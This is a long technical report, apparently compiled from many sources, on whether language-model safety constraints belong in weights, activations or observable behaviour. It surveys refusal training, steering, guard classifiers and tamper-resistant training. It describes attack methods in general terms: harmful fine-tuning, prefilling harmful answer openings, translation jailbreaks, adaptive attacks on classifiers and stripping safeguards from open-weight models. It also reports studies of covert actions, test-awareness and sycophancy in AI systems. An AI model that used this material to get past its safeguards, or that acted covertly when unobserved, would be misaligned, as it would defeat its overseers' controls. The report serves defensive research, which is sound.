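# Safety constraints on language models: in the weights, the activations or the observable behaviour

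## What it means to put a constraint in weights, activations or behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It produces an answer by repeating this step. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. In this report, a safety constraint is a requirement that a model not do something harmful, or not be able to do it, together with whatever enforces that requirement.

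Researchers disagree about where to enforce safety constraints. Some want to enforce them in the weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers that define the model. Some prefer the activations (or representations), the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each input. Others would specify behaviour, meaning the outputs that anyone can observe, and then train and test the model for it. Another view is that dangerous knowledge should never enter the weights.

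### The model as a function

The weights θ and the input x together determine the activations h, and the model computes the output y from h. A language model does this in many stages, which *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) writes as a chain. An embedding step turns the text into vectors, a stack of blocks transforms them in sequence, and a final step turns the result into scores for the next token. Each block has its own activations. The weights stay the same between requests, while the activations change with every input.

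The smallest network with an intermediate value has two weights, a and b. It computes h = a·x and then y = b·h, so y = b·a·x. Three different settings of the weights give y = 6x:

| Weights | h when x = 1 | y when x = 1 | y if someone adds 1 to h | a² + b² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 2, b = 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| a = 3, b = 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| a = 1, b = 6 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 37 |

No test of outputs can distinguish these networks, but they can respond differently when their activations are monitored or changed, or when they are trained further. An alarm that goes off when the intermediate value h exceeds 2.5 would respond to the input 1 in only one of them. Adding the same amount to h changes the three outputs by different amounts, because b multiplies it. One small step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the output by an amount proportional to a² + b²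 (for x = 1 and a given error), so the output of the network with weights 1 and 6 changes almost three times as much as the others.

The same holds for matrices. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that multiplying the first weight matrix of a two-layer linear network by any invertible matrix g, and the second by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged. They find similar symmetries in attention, a core component of the transformers behind most language models. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, looked at which inputs produce similar activations in small nonlinear networks. These patterns of similarity can be nearly uncorrelated between networks that compute exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that compute different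 functions. This shows what is possible in toy networks, but how much two trained language models differ internally is an empirical question.

### Where a constraint is stated, stored and checked

People who ask whether a constraint is in the weights or the activations usually combine three questions: which quantity the developer states the constraint on, what holds it once the developer has finished, and where anyone checks it.

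A safety constraint can be defined at one level, implemented at another and tested at a third, as in circuit breaking. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. The constraint is defined on activations, but training implements it in the weights, through small added matrices, and the evaluation counts harmful outputs under attack. Circuit breaking is therefore an activation method if classified by where the constraint is defined, and a weight method if classified by where it is implemented.

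Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. The developer again specifies the change in terms of activations, but the vector is stored in the software that serves the model, and the weight file doesn't change. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that a layer computes W·h + b, where W is a weight matrix, h is the layer's input and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector v gives W·h + (b + v), which is the same layer with a different bias. A developer can therefore get the same outputs by adding v to the stored bias instead of applying it at run time. (A layer without a bias needs one added.) A constant vector can't generally reproduce a change to W exactly, because the effect of that change depends on h, so *First-Order Steering* (2026) treats steering as a first-order approximation of a weight update and bounds the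 error.

| Safeguard | Stated on | Stored in | Usually checked on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training to refuse | outputs | weights | outputs |
| Circuit breaking | activations | weights | outputs |
| Steering | activations | serving software, or a bias | outputs |
| Probe that flags harmful requests | activations | a separate small classifier | the classifier's verdicts |
| Output filter | outputs | a separate classifier | outputs |
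| Removing hazardous training data | training data | weights, as an absence | answers to knowledge questions |

Most entries in the right-hand column are outputs, whatever the method. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) judge that practically all useful assessments are behavioural at present, because researchers do not understand model internals well enough to evaluate safety from them. So a developer can decide against stating or storing a constraint in behaviour and still depend on behaviour for evidence that the constraint works.

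### Propensity and capability

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that could teach somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains, which makes its propensity safe but not its capability. Most of what people call alignment concerns propensity. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

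The distinction matters because the two kinds of limit fail in different ways. An attacker needs only to get past the refusal if the knowledge is still in the model's weights, but has to supply the knowledge if it is missing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates refusal-based from ignorance-based safeguards in this way. Circuit breaking is hard to classify. It targets the ability to produce harmful output and is meant to make generation break down even after a refusal has failed, but scrambled activations do not prove that the underlying knowledge is gone. The same doubt applies to unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability or body of knowledge from an existing model. The usual test is whether further training brings the capability back quickly (relearning).

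The right tool also depends on the kind of limit a developer wants. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) interpret existing studies as showing that filtering whole scientific domains from the training data can build durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

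### What a constraint may have to survive

Few people run a model exactly as it left training, and the mildest common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to save memory. It isn't meant to affect safety, but sometimes it does. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares small models with their 4-bit versions. After quantization, Qwen2.5-3B refused 6.4 percentage points fewer safe requests, while Llama-3.2-3B changed by only 0.4 points on the same requests. The Qwen2.5-3B shift falls short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.083 after correction). Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer harmless requests written in the style of an attack. General damage to the model does not explain the pattern, because Llama-3.2-3B lost the least capability of the three at 4 bits but had the largest shift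 on one of the study's main measures. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can weaken refusal or unintentionally strengthen it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A bank that trains a chat model on its own customer records is doing benign fine-tuning, but may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Harmful fine-tuning is meant to weaken refusals, for instance by training on examples of compliance with dangerous requests. Neither kind needs much hardware any more because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adjusts 131,072, which is under 1% as many.

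Researchers call changes of this sort tampering when they undermine safeguards. The term covers edits to activations as well as weights, and Hossain and colleagues apply it to accidental changes as well as attacks. Tamper resistance is how much modification a safeguard withstands while the model stays useful. This definition excludes changes that ruin the model, such as overwriting its weights with noise, because a ruined model is of no use to an attacker. Casper and colleagues add pruning (deleting weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models) as changes that can impair safety, and observe that work on tamper resistance has mostly tested fine-tuning.

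Distillation goes further, because the new model may keep none of the original weights. A student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible output. If the student starts from random weights, it can learn about the teacher's constraint only through the examples it sees. If it starts as an existing model, it already has its own knowledge and may or may not refuse requests. In the toy case, a student that learns y = 6x from a teacher with weights 2 and 3 may well settle on 1 and 6, and anything the developer had built to rely on h = 2 would be lost.

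The last possibility is a new architecture, which means changing the number, width or type of the layers or how they are connected. A network that computes y = c·x with c = 6 reproduces the toy outputs but has no h to constrain. Real cases are less extreme, but a steering vector of 3,072 numbers can't be added to activations of 4,096 numbers, so someone has to find a way to translate it or make a new one.

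### Who holds the weights

Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so a constraint that is adequate for a hosted model can be worthless for an open one.

Filters, probes and run-time steering sit outside the weights, so they operate only if whoever runs the model chooses to run them too. Casper and colleagues describe external safeguards on open-weight models as "trivial" to disable. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues note that these defences depend on a provider controlling the fine-tuning, as a company does when it sells fine-tuning as a service. For a downloaded model, the developer is left with the constraints it built into the weights before release.

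Developers also cannot take back a model's weights once they have released them. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread irreversibly and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Casper and colleagues argue that a user can undo any model's safeguards given enough data and training, so tamper resistance can only make this harder.

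### The measures

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. A high rate is good on harmful prompts but bad on harmless ones, so a sensible evaluation reports the rate for each.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge (a person, a program or another model) counts as eliciting the unwanted behaviour. It can mislead because it depends heavily on how the judge defines success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When success meant only that at least one response contained no stock refusal phrase, the attack worked in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. When a language model graded the answers for specific and convincing content, it worked in 4, or 2.7%. Many of one model's responses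 merely translated the request back into English.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which for p = 0.01 reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain that two attack success rates support a comparison only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate validly measures its own quantity. Many published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions.

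StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, grades the content of an answer as well as the absence of a refusal. The benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts. A grading model records whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8,

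which runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625; any refusal scores 0. On responses that people had also labelled, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average on this scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The score mixes propensity with capability by design, so a low value can mean that the model refused or that it had nothing useful to offer. Hossain and colleagues found a trap at the high end too: heavy tampering can produce models that score as harmful but have lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. They therefore count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

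The usual measure of capability by itself is accuracy on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, since publishing the dangerous part would defeat the purpose. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not prove a model unsafe, because building a weapon also takes the reasoning to combine many steps. Their paper describes 4,157 questions, while the subsets listed in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, add up to 3,668, so comparing results from different versions requires some care.

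A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and scores each input, for example on how likely the request is to be harmful. Its performance can be measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe to tell refusals from compliant answers in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and it reached an AUROC of about 1.0. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so if fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold fixed beforehand may start to flag harmless requests.

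## The case for behaviour: specify the outputs, then train and test for them

A language model harms people through its outputs: the text it writes and, when it works as an agent, the commands it runs and the emails it sends. An activation that never affects an output harms nobody. This is why some people want to place safety constraints on behaviour. They treat the three toy networks that compute y = 6x as equivalent, and a rule about y covers all of them.

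People can also write a rule about outputs in ordinary language, so those who know nothing about neural networks can debate it. OpenAI makes this argument at length in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the public document that sets out how its models should behave. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, OpenAI argues, nobody could debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. With a published text, users can tell whether a surprising answer is a bug or a policy, and the company has to make policy changes explicit. OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to remove the need for such a text, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs between values are right.

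The same text can also stay in use after the models it governs are replaced. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out token formats and training recipes, because these may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT and introduced GPT-5.6 Sol. A steering vector made for GPT-5 would have needed checking, and probably remaking, each time the model changed, while most of the Spec carried over.

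### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It therefore reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

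The values are built on a chain of command. Each instruction has an authority level (root, system, developer, user or guideline, from highest to lowest), and when two instructions conflict, a model should follow the one with the higher level. Root-level rules come only from the Spec. No user or developer can override the rule against helping someone make a bomb, but a user who wants the model to mock them can override the rule against abuse, which is only a default. Safety constraints are thus exceptions to a general duty to obey. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

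Mowshowitz found a few substantive changes. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The Spec also contains a root-level rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This rule matters for testing because a model that gives less weight to side effects when a task looks like a test gives its developer misleading results.

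Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The company calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The document is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people. The constitution's primary author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, says in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026) that it is meant to explain Claude's position in the world so that Claude "can use good judgment in difficult cases".

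Anthropic's constitution for Claude is only partly a constraint on outputs. It includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). An evaluator can check an answer against a ban, but Anthropic relies mostly on principles. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Virtue is harder to test, since a single answer rarely shows whether a model has it.

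Neither company claims that its models already behave as the documents require. Some of the shortfall is delay, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models. It admitted in October that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). OpenAI also concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in a new situation. Anthropic promises to report departures from the intended behaviour in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little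 independent guidance on writing these documents and identified eight open problems.

### From a written rule to a trained model

A rule on paper has no effect on a model until training turns it into weights. One rule from the first draft of the Spec, in May 2024, is simple enough to follow the whole way. OpenAI wrote that a model should comply with applicable laws and should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. The draft's example is a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. The ideal response is "I can't help with that", and the non-ideal one begins to list methods. (OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the uses of this example described here are illustrations of the general technique.)

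The simplest technique is to train on demonstrations. The developer collects many such prompts, pairs each with an ideal answer and trains the model to imitate the answers. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the ideal answer, given the tokens before it. The model learns what to write, but the demonstrations contain no information about how bad the alternatives are.

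Preference training uses both answers to teach a second network, the reward model, to give the ideal answer a higher score r than the non-ideal one. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so scores of 2 and −1 correspond to a probability of about 95%. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this process.

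A model can do the rating instead of people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then had a model apply such principles to choose the better of two answers. Anthropic still takes this approach, using its constitution to produce synthetic training data and rank responses, as Azar reported.

The grader matters as much as the rule. A grader that rewards any refusal of a question about theft will produce a model that also refuses to help a shopkeeper prevent it. OpenAI changed its guidance from refusals to safe completions in September 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding training, in which the reward is an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. If both run from 0 to 1, a detailed guide to shoplifting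 might score 1 × 0 = 0 and a flat refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An answer that declines to give methods but explains the legal consequences, and where to find help with the cost of food, might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The grader scores what the model wrote, so the training doesn't depend on sorting prompts into good and bad beforehand.

With all these techniques, the model has to infer the rule from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the rule itself. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, applied it to OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer:

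1. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant part of the written policy, and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers.
2. A grading model, which also has the policy, discards poor examples.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers that remain, so that the model has to recall the rule unaided.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that has the policy but does not see the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues hid it to avoid rewarding the model for deceptive reasoning.

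In the shoplifting case, the trained model would reason that the user wants help with a crime, apply the rule against facilitating one, and look for something useful it can still offer. Guan and colleagues found that the method made models harder to manipulate into harmful answers and also reduced refusals of harmless requests, two aims that usually conflict. The method also generalised better to situations unlike the training data.

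In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 on written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that the user or developer would want. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the trained model more often recognised that it was being tested, which Schoen and colleagues showed reduces covert actions.

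Training can also leave a long document in the weights, although a model that can recite a document's rules won't necessarily follow them. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation). Willison reports that Askell soon confirmed the text was part of Claude's training.

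### From the rule to a test

A test item for the shoplifting rule needs a prompt that was absent from training, such as one asking how to take a security tag off a coat without setting off the alarm. A grading model checks the answer against the rule. A companion item, in which a shopkeeper asks what tricks staff should watch for, detects whether the model has only learned to refuse anything about theft. Neither item depends on the model's internals, so the developer can run both on a successor, a competitor's model, or a distilled student that may have lost its teacher's refusals.

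OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 update, included early results on how well models followed the Spec across a broad range of scenarios. In March 2026 the company released Model Spec Evals, a suite that tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples each. Newer models comply more with the Spec, and OpenAI regards most of the improvement as real but attributes a small part of it to judging older models by more recent policies.

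Such a suite is only as good as its examples. OpenAI wants the examples in the Spec to lie near a decision boundary, where two readings of a rule lead to different answers. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October version is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. Tests would have the same problem. If every reasonable reading of a rule gives the same answer to a test item, passing it doesn't show which reading the model has learned.

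### Guard classifiers that read only text

A developer can also enforce a rule on outputs with a separate model. A guard classifier reads the user's prompt, the answer or both, and decides whether to let them through. Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced in *Llama Guard* (2023), is a 7-billion-parameter language model that takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and labels the conversation safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models (2025) read a policy that the developer supplies at run time and reason about whether the content breaks it, so the developer can revise a rule by editing the text, without retraining the model.

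Guards of this kind don't use the model's activations, so a developer can replace the model and keep the guard. The guard's accuracy may still change, for example if the new model writes longer answers or discusses dangerous subjects more fluently.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known results, from a system built at Anthropic. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mostly about chemical weapons, and had a language model generate a large set of examples from it. They used the examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier scores the text as it appears and can stop it partway. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation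 by 23.7%.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, though. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, several of them text classifiers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero. Like any safeguard outside the weights, a guard also offers little protection for an open-weight model.

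### How deep does refusal training go?

The most serious objection to this approach is that training on outputs may teach a model little more than how to begin a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the base models they were made from. At each position in a set of harmful answers, the researchers measured how far the chat model's probabilities for the next token had moved from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards.

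In base models, which had no refusal training, starting the answer with "I cannot fulfill" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 5.4% for Llama and from 85.4% to 2.7% for Gemma. A base model that has started to refuse will usually continue, because that is how refusals go in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore achieve a near-perfect refusal rate by changing only the opening words of the answer.

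Simple arithmetic shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the probability that the model starts to comply multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.95 before training. Training that cuts the first to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged lowers the product from 0.86 to below 0.01, so the model passes an ordinary test. But if something gets the model past the opening, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.95.

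The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose is to train on recoveries. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal, and the model learns to produce the refusal from that point. In half the examples k is 0, which is normal refusal training. In the rest it is a random number up to 100. They continued training the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests treated in this way, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. They then measured how often each version produced harmful content when part of a harmful answer was already in place:

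| Tokens of a harmful answer already in place | Original chat model | After training on recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The benefit was smaller against attacks that search automatically for text to add to the prompt. On the same set of harmful requests, their success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

The work of Qi and colleagues gives the behavioural approach some support, because they found a gap in the training data and narrowed it with more training on outputs, without specifying anything about activations. But the original model had passed the usual tests almost perfectly, and they saw the weakness only when they intervened in the answer.

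Later work supports training models to recover from unsafe openings but also shows the limits of this approach. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to produce a special token that discards an unsafe partial answer and starts again. This cut Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 6.1% to 1.5% and also helped against four kinds of attack that the training had not covered. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tests harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens, far beyond the 100 on which Qi and colleagues trained. In open models from several families, refusal rates fell sharply once a harmful answer was well under way. Inserting the marker that opens the model's turn into the middle of the answer restored refusals almost every time. The models could evidently still recognise the harm at that depth, although their training had not taught them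 to act on it there. But this fix runs in the serving software, so it is dependable only for hosted models.

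## The case for weights: safeguards that resist further training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can discard everything the developer built around the weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) mentions a Reddit tutorial on removing the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion "in 5 seconds". Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but a little further training can undo it. In one case, somebody fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan, mostly toxic content and hate speech, and set it to post there. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights and hard to train away.

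The argument also matters to developers who don't plan an open release. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved applicants, but the weights soon leaked. Henderson and colleagues conclude that developers should assume their weights will eventually become accessible and should make them as harmless as possible. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) add that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may become liable if malicious users can easily customise their models to cause it.

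Ordinary safety training doesn't make safeguards resist further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities, so removing the wrapper restores the original behaviour. A developer who publishes the weights has to train the model before release to stay safe after others fine-tune it. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can instead intervene during the process, for instance by projecting weight updates away from directions that matter for safety.

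### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues define success by cost. An attacker can always train a model from scratch, so a safeguard has done its job if the released weights are no better a starting point than random ones. For an attacker with n training examples, they measure

E(n) = (best score starting from the released weights) − (best score starting from random weights),

where the attacker may search for good training settings in both cases. For an ordinary pretrained model, E(n) is usually well above zero, which is why people fine-tune. In an ideal self-destructing model it is zero or less on the harmful task, while the model stays good at everything else.

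Henderson and colleagues' algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, reverses the usual aim of meta-learning, which is to find weights from which a few steps of training lead to good performance. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for K steps, measure how well the attacker has done, and adjust the starting weights so that the attacker does worse. They also keep training the model on a task they want it to retain, because otherwise it would lose all its abilities.

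The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies. The goal was a model that could still identify a person's profession but was hard to train to identify gender. All pronouns were replaced with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialised model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from 10 examples. Attackers who tried 50 combinations of training settings did about as well starting from the protected model as from random weights. The protection depended on K, the number of fine-tuning steps simulated while training the safeguard. With K = 0, the model was made bad at identifying gender but had no protection against further training. With K = 16, the protection held even when attackers trained for up to 1,000 steps.

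Later researchers simulate the attack mainly because of the contrast between K = 0 and K = 16. The experiment was tiny. Henderson and colleagues also point out that the developer must know the harmful use in advance and collect data for it. They trained the model directly on the profession task, so the result doesn't show that a protected model can still learn other useful tasks.

### From image models to language models

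In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to image models. They took a classifier trained on ten kinds of object and tried to stop anyone adapting it to CIFAR-10, a different set of ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. After 20 passes through the new data, the unprotected model reached 84.8%, a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the protected model reached 15.2%. An attacker would therefore have done better to train a new model than to adapt the protected one. The protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

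Part of Deng and colleagues' contribution was a better loss function. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability p. The usual loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the label's score has size 1 − p. If a defender tries to increase this loss, the gradient grows as the classifier gets worse, reaching 0.99 at p = 0.01, and training tends to diverge. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p. This gradient shrinks as the classifier approaches the poor performance the defender wants, falling to 0.01 at p = 0.01.

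*Representation noising* is a different method, designed for language models. *Representation Noising* (2024) assumes that the defender loses all control once the attacker has the weights. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the training has three aims: to make the model worse at generating harmful text, to preserve its ability on harmless tasks, and to push its activations on harmful text towards random noise. If those activations carry little information about the text, further training should have little to use in restoring the model's ability to generate it. The method doesn't use a simulated attacker. The original paper claims protection only against "in-distribution" attacks, where the attacker's data resemble the defender's.

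### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues used a simulated attacker in training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They call the method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and used it mainly to keep the model from recovering knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, as measured by the WMDP benchmark.

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. Here it was training that pushes the activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors, with a different vector for each token. Tamper-resistance training then repeats these steps 750 times:

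1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop. For biosecurity there are six simulated attackers, which differ in their data and learning rate. Some train on harmless text before switching to hazardous text.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, measure a tamper-resistance loss on the altered weights, using hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on.
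3. Average the gradients of that loss over the points measured, which gives g_TR.
4. Return to the original weights θ and compute the gradient g_retain of a second loss, the retain loss, on harmless text.
5. Discard the altered copy and update the original weights:

θ ← θ − η(λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain).

Here η is the learning rate, and the two λ values set the balance between resisting attacks and preserving ability. For biosecurity they are 4 and 1.

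The tamper-resistance loss is the negative entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and for Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens, that maximum is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. Training therefore favors weights that leave the model guessing at random about hazardous text even after an attacker has fine-tuned it on such text. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did that, the model learned to raise the loss sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the loss stayed low at later ones. With entropy, the attacker eventually failed along the whole 64-step path.

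The retain loss combines the usual next-token loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and the activations it had before this stage of training. TAR is thus a weight method that depends partly on a constraint on activations. In the 2024 preprint, removing the activation term lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 54.9% to 49.6%.

Computing exactly how the starting weights affect the end of an attack would require working out how each of the 64 steps would have changed from a slightly different start. TAR avoids this computation by writing the attacked weights as θ + Δ and treating Δ as a constant, which lets it apply the gradient measured on the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

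The approximation assumes that moving the starting weights by some amount moves the final weights by the same amount. A model with a single weight θ shows how rough this can be. Suppose the attacker's loss is (θ − 5)²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step takes θ to 0.9θ + 0.5, so moving the starting weight by 1 moves the result by 0.9. After 64 steps, it moves the result by only about 0.001, while the approximation still gives 1. The error is smaller at the far lower learning rates used in real attacks, but the argument for the approximation is that it works in experiments.

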